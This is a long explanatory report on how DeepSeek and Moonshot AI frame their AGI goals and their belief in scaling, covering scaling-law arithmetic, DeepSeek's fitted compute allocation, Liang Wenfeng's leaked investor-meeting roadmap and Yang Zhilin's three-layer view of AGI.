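# The AGI goals of DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI, StepFun and Alibaba, and their belief in scaling

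## The five firms and what it means to believe in scaling

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with roughly human-level ability across most intellectual tasks. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI, StepFun and Alibaba, all Chinese developers, say they are working toward it. Alibaba's stated final aim is artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that broadly exceeds human ability and can improve itself. All five firms build large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. To plan a route from these models to AGI, a firm has to decide how much it expects from scaling, which means improving a model by making it larger and using more data and computing power. It should put its money into chips if it expects scaling to be enough to reach AGI, and otherwise reserve a substantial share for finding new methods.

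### The firms

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 and funded it with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using mathematical models and had been his main venture until then. In a July 2024 interview, translated and annotated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang said he had no short-term plans to raise outside capital. By September 2026, China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) put DeepSeek's valuation at around $74 billion. DeepSeek's leading model in late 2026 is V4.1-Flash, released on 10 September and updated on 17 October, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities* (2026). "Flash" models are the smaller, cheaper line, and a V4.1-Pro is due to follow. In the meantime, DeepSeek has been sending every request for its previous flagship, V4-Pro, to V4.1-Flash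 (DeepSeek, 2026).

Moonshot AI was founded in early 2023. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, has a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University, had already started one company, and owns about 51.8% of Moonshot's domestic entity, Caixin Global reports. Outside investors, including Alibaba and Tencent, fund the company. Wallstreetcn's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* cites a report by the news outlet LatePost that Moonshot had filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing, on which Moonshot declined to comment. *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (Kitson, 2026) gave the first quarter of 2027 as the likely date. Moonshot's flagship model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from October 2026. It is a further-trained version of July's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), according to Moonshot's product site, Kimi.

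Zhipu AI, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019. The computer scientist Tang Jie is a co-founder, and Zhang Peng is chief executive. Zhipu went public in January 2026, and China Money Network put its market value at $66 billion in September. In November, Zhipu released its newest model, GLM-5.4, to subscribers of its coding service. The model can understand images and accept a million tokens of input, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). Zhipu's management expected to launch GLM-5.5 in December with about 3 trillion parameters, up from 745 billion in the existing base model, according to 吕 (2026), in *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出*.

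Jiang Daxin, a former Microsoft vice-president, founded StepFun in April 2023. Yin Qi, co-founder of the computer-vision firm Megvii, has been its chairman since January 2026. Jiang still runs research and daily operations, while Yin handles strategy, capital and consumer devices, according to Huxiu's *阶跃星辰* (2026). StepFun relies largely on investors' money. It raised more than 5 billion yuan in one round and nearly $2.5 billion in the next, ahead of a planned Hong Kong listing. Tencent is among the backers, according to DoNews' *阶跃星辰*. StepFun released its flagship model, Step 5, on 1 December 2026. Yicai's *阶跃Step 5正式发布！万亿参数以下综合智能全球第一* (2026) reported that it scored 40 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the highest of any model known to have fewer than a trillion parameters.

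Alibaba is the exception among the five firms because AI is only one of its businesses. Jack Ma and his co-founders started it in Hangzhou in 1999 as an online marketplace, and Eddie Wu has been chief executive since 2023. The company can fund its Qwen models from its shopping and cloud-computing income, and its shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, so it doesn't need venture investors. Its flagship model in summer 2026 was Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. Wallstreetcn included the release in its August headlines.

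These firms are connected through people and investors. Moonshot's Yang was a student in the Tsinghua laboratory of Zhipu's Tang Jie. Alibaba owns part of Moonshot, and Tencent has invested in both Moonshot and StepFun. Because of these ties, it would be a mistake to count the same belief about scaling at two of the five firms as two independent judgments.

### How the models work

Pretraining is the first phase of training and uses by far the most data. The model reads text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next in the text. Developers repeat this process over trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token.

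Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts a task, such as solving a mathematics problem or fixing a faulty program. A check scores the attempt, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. The model gets far less feedback this way, often a single score for thousands of tokens of work, but it can find solutions that no human wrote down.

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The model runs once for every token it writes, so a longer chain uses more computation on that problem.

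An agent is a model that works in a loop with software. It chooses an action, such as running a command, reads the result, and chooses again. Kimi describes an internal test in which K3.1 Pro built a simulator of human walking and refined the controller through 167 missions. At first the simulated figure collapsed within seconds, but by the end it walked for 11.2 seconds. This is a single demonstration picked by the developer, but it shows the kind of work the word "agent" now covers.

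Mixture of experts makes a model larger without a proportional increase in the computing per token. Many layers contain parallel blocks called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. The total number of parameters determines how much the model can store and how much memory it occupies, while the computing per token depends on the active parameters, which are the ones used for that token. StepFun's Step 5 Preview has 600 billion parameters, of which 27 billion are active, according to *阶跃星辰发布旗舰模型Step 5 Preview* (高, 2026). A total such as "2.8 trillion parameters" is therefore a poor guide to what a model cost to train.

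### The scaling law

Belief in scaling began with a measurement. Researchers at OpenAI showed in 2020 that the prediction error of language models fell along smooth curves as the models grew. The best-known form of the result is from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on amounts of text from 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this equation to the outcome:

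L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, the average prediction error per token. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so lower is better.
- N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E = 1.69 is the error that remains however large N and D become, because text is partly unpredictable.
- A = 406.4 and α = 0.34 set how much error comes from the model being too small, and how fast that part shrinks as N grows.
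- B = 410.7 and β = 0.28 do the same for too little data.

Everything above E is the reducible error, and scaling can act on nothing else.

To turn the equation into a compute budget, one needs to know how much computation training takes. This is approximately C ≈ 6ND, where C is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) and N counts only active parameters. The six comes from the operations each parameter requires per token, which are one multiplication and one addition to make the prediction and about four more operations to work out how to adjust the parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues' model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, all of them active, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

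The 6ND rule needs care with the newest designs. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion active parameters for input and 16 billion for output, so it has no single value of N. GLM-5.4 has what 吕 calls a Loop Transformer architecture. Such designs normally pass data through the same layers several times, so each parameter is used several times per token and 6ND with a plain parameter count underestimates training compute. The loss equation also needs care, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to models without experts.

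Now suppose a developer has twenty times as much computing as before. How should it divide the increase, and what does it gain? Minimising the reducible error for a fixed C gives an N that grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and a D that grows as C^(α/(α+β)). With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28 the exponents are about 0.45 and 0.55. Twenty times the computing then pays for a model 3.9 times as large and 5.2 times as much text. Both error terms shrink by the same factor:

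20^(−αβ/(α+β)) = 20^(−0.154) ≈ 0.63

The reducible error falls by about 37%.

The 37% reduction in reducible error is a much smaller reduction in total loss. At Chinchilla's compute budget, the best division of computing leaves a reducible error of about 0.24 above the floor of 1.69. Twenty times the computing lowers that error to 0.15, so the total loss falls from 1.93 to 1.84, a drop of less than 5%. The model's typical (geometric-mean) probability for the correct next token rises from 14.5% to about 16%, and at the floor it would be about 18%. Halving the reducible error would take roughly 90 times the computing, and halving it again would multiply the computing by another 90. The curve supports both optimistic and pessimistic readings, because the loss never stops falling but each further step requires a multiple of the computing used for the one before.

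The constants are also only estimates. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, re-examined the data and found a noticeably larger β, about 0.37. With its values, the same twentyfold increase cuts the reducible error by about 41%. Better architecture and better data also shift the curve. In the interview that ChinaTalk translated, Liang guessed that the best Chinese laboratories needed about four times as much computing as the best foreign ones for the same result. He attributed a factor of two to model structure and training, and another factor of two to the use of data. If he was right, closing that gap would have helped the Chinese laboratories as much as quadrupling their number of chips.

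### Why lower error is not general intelligence

The equation predicts the loss a larger model will reach, but not how intelligent it will be or what abilities it will have. The loss, L, is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are ordinary, such as the second half of a common phrase or a closing bracket. Whether a proof is valid may depend on a few tokens that barely affect the average.

Predicting text is also a narrower target than AGI. A model that reached the floor E would predict human writing, including its errors, as well as anything could. That would not show that it could learn a new skill on the job after training, or handle objects in a room, and several of the five firms count abilities like these as part of AGI.

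A serious argument on the other side is that a model has to track what a text is about to predict the next line of a proof or the last page of a detective story really well, so training it to reduce prediction error pushes it toward understanding. The evidence so far supports much of this. Chinchilla used about as much computing as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but it had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more data. It beat Gopher by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Lower loss has generally gone with greater ability on the tests people have run, but it is a further bet that this correlation extends to every intellectual task, and the scaling law cannot settle it.

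### What "scaling" came to include

Until 2024, scaling mostly meant pretraining larger models on more text. In September of that year OpenAI released o1, a model that had learned through reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought, and reported that its results improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think before answering. DeepSeek measured both effects in its January 2025 paper on its R1 model. In an experimental version, R1-Zero, reinforcement learning alone raised the share of problems solved on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American school students, from 15.6% to 71.0%. Letting the trained model answer each problem many times and taking the most common answer raised the score to 86.7% without further training.

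A developer pays for pretraining and reinforcement learning once per model, but pays for thinking time whenever a user asks a question.

By late 2026 the wider sense is the normal one. K3.1 Pro has the same base as K3 but used much more compute after pretraining. Moonshot's engineers write on Kimi that they arranged things so that "each increment of RL [reinforcement learning] compute delivers stable, predictable returns". They describe this newer phase of training in the terms of the 2022 law, but the evidence is not yet of the same kind. On Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks, the score rose from 55.95% to 61.2%, a real gain, but two scores are too few to establish a trend. Reinforcement learning also works best where a machine can check the answer, and much of what people do at work can't be checked that way.

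DeepSeek's September release is harder to interpret as evidence about scaling. V4.1-Flash, the smallest model in its new family, outperforms V4-Pro, and the company credits both new pretraining methods and larger-scale reinforcement learning. The benchmark results alone don't show how much each contributed.

### Three claims

People who say that they "believe in scaling" may be making any of three claims.

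- Sufficiency: enlarging today's methods will by itself produce AGI.
- Necessity: AGI needs much more scale, whether or not it also needs new methods.
- No ceiling: no limit to the gains from scaling is yet visible.

Scaling could be necessary for AGI, and show no visible ceiling, without being sufficient. For example, an invented research director named Wen might tell a conference: "Our error has kept falling along the same curve for four years. Nobody will build AGI with the computing power we have now; we'll need a hundred times more. But our model forgets by evening whatever a customer taught it that morning, and making it bigger has never changed that."

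Wen's first sentence claims that scaling has no ceiling, her second that it is necessary, and her last that it is not sufficient. These claims are consistent, because the curve measures prediction error, and L(N, D) has no term for lasting memory of what happens after training. Wen would buy more chips and also pay a team to work on memory. A journalist could make her look like a believer in scaling by quoting only her remark about the curve, or like a sceptic by quoting only the one about the customer.

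The claims also need different evidence. The no-ceiling claim is the easiest to support, because a straight line on a chart is enough, but the line covers only the range already tried. The case for necessity rests on what current models can't do, and efficiency gains weaken it, because each time a small new model overtakes a large old one, the scale needed for a given level of ability has dropped. Sufficiency is the hardest to test, because when a model of one size falls short of AGI, a larger one might still reach it, so only success would settle the question.

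The meaning of "today's methods" also changes over time. In 2022 it meant pretraining on text, while in 2026 it also includes reinforcement learning, long chains of thought and agents that use tools. Someone who said in 2022 that today's methods were insufficient, and now says they are sufficient, may not have changed their mind, so the date of a statement matters as much as its wording.

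## DeepSeek: language models first, then continual learning

Liang Wenfeng has described AGI as DeepSeek's goal since the month the company was named, but his view of how to reach it has changed a lot. In 2023 he had a conjecture about language and thought. By May 2026 he had an ordered list of steps, and he told investors that nobody in the world had found a working method for the next one, continual learning, which is the ability to keep acquiring lasting knowledge and skill after training.

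### The interviews of 2023 and 2024

Liang gave two long interviews to Waves (暗涌), a Chinese business publication. In the May 2023 interview, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), Waves asked him whether DeepSeek would train a general model or one for a single field such as finance. "We're going to do AGI," he answered. He called large language models "probably a necessary step" toward it and said models with vision would come later.

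Liang started with language because, he suggested, human thinking might itself be a language process, in which people weave language in their heads and believe they are thinking. If that's right, a program that models language well enough is modelling thought, and something like human intelligence could emerge from it without eyes or a body. But if much of human intelligence is spatial or physical, a language model can only be one part of an AGI. Liang didn't claim to know whether his conjecture was true, and he told Yu that finding out was what excited him most.

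He was firmer about the need for computing power. He said that techniques kept changing but progress always came from models, data and computing, and that OpenAI's GPT-3 had made it clear in 2020 that a lot of computing would be needed.

By the second interview, in July 2024, DeepSeek was betting on three areas: mathematics and code, multimodality (handling images or sound as well as text), and natural language itself. Liang compared mathematics and code to the board game Go because they are closed systems with checkable answers, in which a model might teach itself to a high level. This approach succeeded within six months, when R1-Zero made its large gains on competition mathematics through reinforcement learning alone.

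Liang was less sure about the rest. He said the company had no agreed roadmap and that AGI might take two, five or ten years, though he expected it "in our lifetimes". The English translations differ on multimodality. In the one published alongside Yu's first interview, multimodality and learning in the real human world are "necessary for AGI", while in ChinaTalk's they "might also be a requirement". In both, Liang then says that DeepSeek remains open to all possibilities, so the weaker reading is probably right.

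Some people had begun to doubt scaling by then because OpenAI hadn't released the GPT-5 they expected, but Liang said he was relatively optimistic. He also complained that Chinese companies treated the scaling law like Moore's law, the regular improvement of computer chips, as progress that would arrive if they just waited eighteen months. In his view, generations of researchers in the West had worked to make both happen. He said DeepSeek was designing new model structures because its goal was AGI, and with limited resources it needed better designs before it could build larger models.

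### DeepSeek's own scaling law

DeepSeek published its own measurement before the second interview, in the January 2024 paper *DeepSeek LLM: Scaling Open-Source Language Models with Longtermism*. ("Longtermism" here means a long-term outlook on research, not the ethical doctrine.) Xiao Bi and colleagues at the company wanted to know, before paying for a large training run, how to divide a given amount of computing between a bigger model and more text.

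DeepSeek's researchers trained about ten models at each of eight computing budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, varying how the budget was split between model size and amount of training text. A model that is too big for its budget is trained on too little text, and one that is too small can't make full use of its text. Plotting error against model size gives a U-shaped curve for each budget, with the best split at the lowest point. A curve fitted to the eight lowest points gives a forecast for budgets nobody has tried.

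Bi and colleagues also changed how they counted model size. The usual rule, C ≈ 6ND, leaves out attention, the part of the network that lets each token draw on earlier ones. They calculated that parameter counts could misjudge the computing of small models by as much as 50%, which matters when the small models are the ones you extrapolate from. So they replaced 6N with M, the number of operations the model performs per token, including attention but leaving out the vocabulary layer. Total computing is then C = M × D, where D is again the number of training tokens. The fit was:

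M = 0.1715 × C^0.5243

D = 5.8316 × C^0.4757

The exponents add up to 1 because M times D must equal C. With twenty times the computing, this fit gives 4.8 times as many operations per token and 4.2 times as much text. DeepMind's 2022 equation gave a model 3.9 times as large and 5.2 times as much text for the same increase, so DeepSeek's engineers would put more of the extra computing into the model.

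DeepSeek's researchers attributed the difference to data quality. The exponent for model size was 0.450 on an earlier version of their dataset, 0.524 on the improved version, and 0.578 on OpenWebText2, a smaller public dataset that they considered even cleaner. They suggested that clear, logical text becomes easier to predict after enough training, so extra computing is more useful in a larger model. They tested only three datasets and relied on their own judgment to rank them by quality. But if they're right, a developer can't rely on another paper for the best split between model size and data, and has to measure it again whenever its own data changes.

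The team fitted formulas for two training settings in the same way. The batch size, which is the amount of text the model processes between adjustments, should grow as C^0.3271. The learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment is, should shrink as C^−0.1250. With 20 times the computing, batches should be about 2.7 times as large and the learning rate about 31% lower. Poor settings can make a large model look worse than it is, so these formulas improve the forecast as well as the training.

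DeepSeek then tested the curve from its small experiments by training models with 7 billion and 67 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens each. The curve accurately predicted their error, at what the paper puts at 1,000 times the computing. This is good evidence that DeepSeek could forecast a large model's error from small ones, and it supports the no-ceiling claim over that range. However, the test measured only error in predicting text, and neither model used the mixture-of-experts design that DeepSeek adopted for its main models that same year.

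### The leaked investor meeting

Liang's fullest account of his route comes from an online meeting with investors on 20 May 2026, which he didn't intend for the public. In July a 42-page PDF began to circulate as a transcript of it. According to the notice in the file, which 姚 (2026) quotes in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*, software transcribed a recording of about 3 hours and 44 minutes, AI then tidied the text, nobody separated the speakers, and some names and numbers may be wrong. 姚 found no public copy of the recording and no confirmation from Liang or DeepSeek. However, one of the investing institutions told 李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, that the meeting took place in May and the content was genuine.

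There is also some support from before the leak, in a Bloomberg Law report of 22 May that 姚 points to. In it, unnamed people described Liang restating his commitment to AGI and open source at an investor meeting. After the leak, Liang was reportedly so angry that he paused a new funding round, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. It seems fairly safe to attribute the general argument to Liang, but much less safe to rely on any single word.

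Liang was explaining that a company can give something up now to gain more later. In *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng's Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*, Wu translated a selection edited by Tencent Tech in which Liang's example of such a concession is "not open-sourcing". This reverses his meaning, since open-sourcing an AI model means publishing its parameters for anyone to download. Wu notes that the phrase conflicts with everything else Liang says on the subject and may be a transcription slip. It almost certainly is, because a fuller Chinese text has "open source" at this point. *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (Elsewhere, 2026), which gathered 52 of his remarks from several people, also reports that he called open source a way of giving up profit.

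An investor asked whether DeepSeek's coding agent could catch up with "Office" and "MILES". These are likely garbled names of rival models, probably Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Mythos. Momentum Works, which translated a selection of the questions and answers, says in a note that Miles is DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning software, but that doesn't fit a question about whether DeepSeek could catch up.

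### From language models to agents

Liang compared the development of AI to a ladder, with each stage depending on the ones before it. The stages, in order, are the language model, chain of thought, the agent, continual learning, self-iteration (AI that produces its own successor) and embodied AI (AI that controls a body, such as a robot). He called this order DeepSeek's guess and said other companies might reasonably choose a different one.

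Liang's plan builds on the language model. He thinks current models already outperform people when someone describes a problem clearly and supplies the complete context and instructions. Chain of thought, which he called last year's step, lets a model reach a higher level with the same knowledge. He said models had surpassed the best humans this way in mathematics competitions and programming, but the technique went no further and did not lead to AGI.

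Agents were DeepSeek's stage for 2026. They rely on chain of thought to choose their actions, and can do work that no single answer could complete. Liang gave coding agents the highest priority because an agent that can write programs can do many other jobs. He expects this stage to reach its limit too, when agents have solved every problem they can but still can't replace an employee.

He explained this with an example from an office. After two months at a company, a new employee knows who Xiao Wang is, so you can just say "ask Xiao Wang to come over". An AI without those two months needs to be told who he is, what his job is, where to find him and what to be careful about. It can then do the task, but nobody can write down everything a colleague knows. Models that accept very long inputs reduce this problem but don't remove it, because somebody still has to collect the information, and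 reading it doesn't change the model's parameters.

### Continual learning

Continual learning would fill this gap. Liang said that if an AI could spend two months in a company and learn as a person does, it could replace people everywhere. He also said that a model without continual learning doesn't deserve to be called "next-generation", and by that standard V4.1-Flash still belongs to the current generation. Until continual learning arrives, he said, DeepSeek can only make its models cheaper, faster and somewhat better.

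In Momentum Works' translation, he said that nobody in the world has found a method that really works, and that DeepSeek has promising ideas but "none has been made to work yet". He described continual learning as a problem that may take many techniques together to solve, and warned investors against thinking of it as a technology, like agents. When an investor asked for a timeline, he didn't give one.

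Continual learning is hard partly because the obvious method, adjusting the model's parameters a little after each day's work, tends to damage what the model already knew. A deployed model would also have to decide what is worth learning. In Wu's example, a human corrects a customer-service agent over a refund, and the agent has to judge whether to trust the correction, which customers the rule covers and when it expires, with the risk that one malicious user could spoil everything it learns afterwards.

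Liang puts continual learning ahead of the remaining steps for two reasons. It's the next obstacle he sees for today's agents, and solving it would speed up DeepSeek's own research, which would make the later steps easier. He told investors that there must be a way past it and that it would take time. His claim that a way exists was a belief, since he said later in the same meeting that nobody had found a method that works.

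### Self-iteration and embodied AI

Once a model can learn continually, Liang expects it to do everything people can do, including research, and therefore to develop its own next version. (李 and 温 print "almost everything"; other versions of the transcript have no "almost".) He called this point a singularity and then corrected himself, because he expects a long, gradual process. He told an investor that the process has no critical point but isn't linear either, because AI that speeds up AI research produces a better AI sooner, which speeds up research further.

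Liang thinks a weak form of this has begun. Many people at DeepSeek judge a new model first by how much it helps them build the next one, and second by how useful it is to customers. He said he was "now quite certain" that DeepSeek needs AI's help to reach AGI, though for now the AI works alongside people rather than on its own.

One investor asked whether the taste and intuition that DeepSeek's researchers use to pick what to work on would still matter once AI improves itself. Liang replied that AI has no shortage of either, and that you can see this by asking it to write an essay. This isn't very convincing, because you can judge an essay in minutes, while it may take months and a lot of computing to find out that a research direction is bad. Wu similarly objects that remembering experience isn't the same as posing a question worth researching, so continual learning may be necessary but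 not sufficient for a machine that does everything people do. ChinaTalk points out that the dangers of such a machine never came up in the four hours.

Liang puts robots that do housework and care for the elderly last. Ordinary people need food, clothes and somewhere to live, he said, and a program on a computer can't provide the labour for those, so embodied AI is probably the final step. He would leave it until then because building it now would take exhausting work by people, while after self-iteration the models could do most of that work themselves. He described his order as the easiest one, because each step requires little that is new.

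In the question-and-answer session, Liang very likely said that embodied intelligence "follows easily" once continual learning works. The transcript has "general intelligence" instead, which would make continual learning the last obstacle to AGI, but this is probably a transcription error. Liang goes on to say that building this intelligence by hand would be tiring, bitter work that uses up data and labour, the same complaint he made about embodied intelligence earlier in the meeting.

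Liang didn't settle on a definition of AGI, and said that people could disagree about one and still pursue the goal. When asked how long AGI would take, he gave no number this time. He said Chinese companies might match foreign models within a year or two, but that this wouldn't be AGI, which would at least have to learn continually. He told another investor that an AGI without a body should be able to help build the next version of the model, and one with a body should help build the next robot.

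### Video generation and world models

Liang told investors that DeepSeek won't work on 3D or video generation because they have little to do with the main path to greater intelligence. Companies rushed into video after OpenAI showed its Sora model, as though they needed it to count as AI companies, and the smaller ones later dropped it. Liang agreed that video is a good business, but DeepSeek would take it up only if it were a step toward more intelligence.

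The retreat of the smaller firms is poor evidence for this. It suggests that video models cost too much for a small company, but doesn't show whether a model learns anything valuable about the world from predicting video. Liang's better argument was that DeepSeek can work on language first because it can develop and test its training methods on text alone. A text-only model can't do some tasks, but that doesn't mean the methods used to train it don't work.

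He was milder about world models, which predict how an environment will change. He found the term vague, since people apply it to many things, and said only that such models had little bearing on the upper limit of intelligence "at this stage". ChinaTalk leaves out that qualifier when it reports that he considers them "irrelevant" to higher intelligence. Huxiu's summary above the full text makes the opposite error by listing video generation and world models as components that DeepSeek will develop as needed, but in the transcript he uses the word "component" for multimodality and search.

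Multimodality has become less central to DeepSeek's AGI plans since 2024, when it was one of the company's three bets and a possible requirement for AGI. Liang still promised that V4's successors would be natively multimodal, because users want it, but he no longer described multimodality as part of the route to intelligence and didn't explain why. This is a guess, but the success of R1, which made so much progress with text alone, may have changed his mind.

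### What Liang believes about scaling

"We believe in Scaling," Liang told the investors, in Wu's translation. He said larger models work better and gain abilities that smaller ones don't have. DeepSeek's chips limit the size of its models. Liang works out how large a model the company can train and run on them and builds one that size, but he never concluded that this size was enough.

He said the largest Chinese models in May used tens of billions of active parameters, and he guessed that the largest American ones used about 800 billion. DeepSeek might begin training a model with 150 billion active parameters at the end of 2026 if things went well. He said it could force through a much larger run, but would then have no computing left for the experiments that ought to come first. This shortage of computing also explains his interest in low costs. Greater efficiency helps DeepSeek scale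 because the same chips can support a larger model if each token takes less computation.

Liang made two remarks about whether scaling has a ceiling, and they don't fit together perfectly. He said that when people in Silicon Valley say scaling has reached its end, they are talking about Silicon Valley, because Chinese companies haven't come anywhere near the point where they could find out. Later he said that he saw no ceiling at the American level either. In the first remark, he was in effect admitting that DeepSeek has no evidence either way. In the second, he did claim that there is no ceiling, but he based this on models that he knows only from the outside.

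An investor also asked whether human knowledge would limit models that learn from what people have written. Liang thought they could go beyond it, and mentioned the move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that no human had ever seen. He added that there might still be a limit somewhere, but he couldn't see it now. Go is a favourable example because its rules determine who won, so it is weaker evidence about fields where answers are harder to check.

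Whether Liang thinks scaling is necessary for AGI has to be inferred from several statements. In 2023 he said that language models were probably a necessary step and that progress needed a lot of computing. In 2024 he gave AGI as the reason DeepSeek had to prepare for larger models. In 2026 he called computing the biggest bottleneck and said he would spend all the new money on chips if he could find enough at a reasonable price. But he also told investors that resources were not a problem and that DeepSeek would certainly build AGI if its team stayed together. Wu notes the contradiction. The statements can be reconciled if Liang thinks AGI needs far more computing and expects to get it. He doubted that chip production would still be holding China back in five years, and said shortages would only delay DeepSeek.

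Liang doesn't claim that scaling is sufficient. In the Chinese transcript, an investor tells him that he seems to have concluded that continuing to scale language models is enough, and Liang answers that he can only say he hasn't seen an upper limit. Momentum Works' translation leaves out the investor's question and attaches the answer to an earlier question about whether AGI will arrive gradually. The answer therefore reads in English as a declaration of faith in scaling, and readers can't see that Liang gave it instead of agreeing that scaling would be enough.

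Another investor asked Liang how DeepSeek should divide its researchers between continual learning, which nobody has solved, and the safer goal of catching up with the best coding agents. Liang said continual learning needed hardly any chips. (The transcript has "CoT" here, but the answer makes sense only if he meant continual learning.) He said it needed ideas from a lot of people thinking about the problem. People at DeepSeek call this a lucky dip, because anyone can try and nobody knows who will find something. If Liang expected continual learning to appear once models became large enough, he would have asked for chips here too.

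## Moonshot AI: scaling laws and getting more from each token

On its GitHub page, Moonshot AI says it wants to solve problems "that will lead humanity to AGI". Its founder, Yang Zhilin, explained how in a February 2024 interview with Overseas Unicorn, a Chinese technology publication. ChinaTalk published an English translation, *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*.

"AI, at its core, is just a set of scaling laws," Yang said when discussing hallucinations, the false statements that models make up. He expected scaling to fix them, though perhaps not in pretraining, because he thought the later training that shapes a model's behaviour had its own scaling law. He also spoke of a scaling law for user data and a Moore's law for the length of text a model can read. He gave no measurements for any of these laws, so they are closer to expectations that scaling will keep helping than to the equation that Hoffmann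 and colleagues fitted to measurements.

Yang was firmest about the need for computing power. He said that in seventy or eighty years of AI research, the only thing that had worked was expanding the "production factors", such as computing and data. He expected Moonshot to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP within a year. He called computing power a necessary condition but didn't claim it was sufficient. He divided AGI technology into three layers, and only the first consisted of making existing language models larger.

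### The three layers

The first layer is next-token prediction plus the scaling law. Yang said this foundation was the same for every company. OpenAI led because it had invested in it for four or five years, and the others were gradually catching up.

The second layer has two unsolved problems. One is to represent the world in a general way, as a computer does by storing everything as zeros and ones. Yang said a language model could handle a book or even a video, but struggled with a large 3D world or all the files on someone's hard drive.

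The other problem is the shortage of data. Yang pictured AI as a black box with a power cable and a data cable, and said the next generation had to keep getting more intelligent with the data cable unplugged, by generating its own training data. This is narrower than the self-iteration Liang Wenfeng expects at DeepSeek, because it covers only the data. Yang thought models could already generate data fairly easily for mathematics and code, but he had no complete solution for general problems. He expected text to run short in 2024 and thought images and video would postpone the shortage by a year or two. He guessed that by 2025 or 2026 most of a model's computing would go into data the model had produced itself.

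The third layer contains the abilities that users notice, including long context (working with very long inputs), multi-step planning and agents. Yang thought solving the second layer's problems would make much more progress possible in the third, where he saw Moonshot's chance against OpenAI.

### Which architectures are worth scaling

Yang wanted a model design to be scalable, meaning that it keeps improving with more computing and data, and general, meaning that it can in principle do any task. He thought BERT, a popular language model of 2019 that fills in missing words, could be scaled up but was not general, because it could not write an article at any size.

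He applied the same test to diffusion, the method behind most image generators, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step. He thought a diffusion model could never be AGI, however large. He said the best video models of the time used at most a tenth as much computing as language models because their designs didn't justify more. Autoregressive models, which generate one piece at a time and use each piece to predict the next, gave up some efficiency but were general enough to pass his test. He was less sure about tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, and suspected that models would eventually read raw bytes or pixels.

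The test is useful because it separates two reasons to stop scaling something. But generality is a judgment about what a design could do at sizes nobody has tried, and researchers can't make that judgment from the scaling law. For example, an error curve for BERT would have shown only steady progress at filling in missing words.

### Why long context mattered

Yang said that "every problem is essentially a long-context problem", and supported this by describing how context lengths had grown. Word2vec, an early method of representing words as numbers, worked with about five words at a time. Recurrent networks raised the effective length to about 20, and their successors raised it to several dozen. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, reached several thousand, and by 2024 the figure was in the hundreds of thousands. He said that with a billion tokens of context, today's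 problems would no longer be problems.

Yang's other reason was personalisation. He thought users would value AI products mainly for how well they adapted to each person, and that a model could adapt by reading its whole history with a user, so developers might stop fine-tuning models for particular purposes. Liang wants models to gain this kind of knowledge through continual learning, while Yang in 2024 seemed to think that long enough inputs, read accurately enough, would be sufficient.

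In Yang's history, better models came with longer context, but each of those designs also changed much else. Kimi K3 accepts a million tokens, so his prediction about a billion is still untested.

### From long context to token efficiency

In interviews around the release of Kimi K2 in July 2025, Yang also argued for token efficiency, which means getting more intelligence out of each token, because high-quality text was growing too slowly to rely on. He wanted models to learn by acting instead of thinking in isolation like brains in a vat. At the AGI-Next summit in Beijing in January 2026, he named token efficiency and long context as the two directions of Moonshot's research.

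Yang added a third, agent swarms, in a speech at Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2026. In a swarm, a model splits a job among several agents that work at the same time. According to TIMEWELL, a Japanese company that wrote up the talk, Yang called the combination of all three "Kimi's Scaling Strategy". Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) had reported that on broad searches a swarm finished up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent and raised the score for finding the right items from 72.8% to 79.0%.

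李 (2026), in *月之暗面Kimi杨植麟 GTC 2026 演讲*, reports that Yang told the audience some standard parts of large models were eight or nine years old and had become bottlenecks. He wanted to rebuild the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), attention and the connections between layers. According to 李, Yang said that scaling was no longer just a matter of adding resources, and that multiplying the gains from the three directions would produce far more intelligence than today's models have. The multiplication is hard to take literally because the gains are of different kinds. Token efficiency lowers prediction error for a given amount of text, while the main gain reported for swarms was speed, and a swarm that finishes sooner may use more computing in total.

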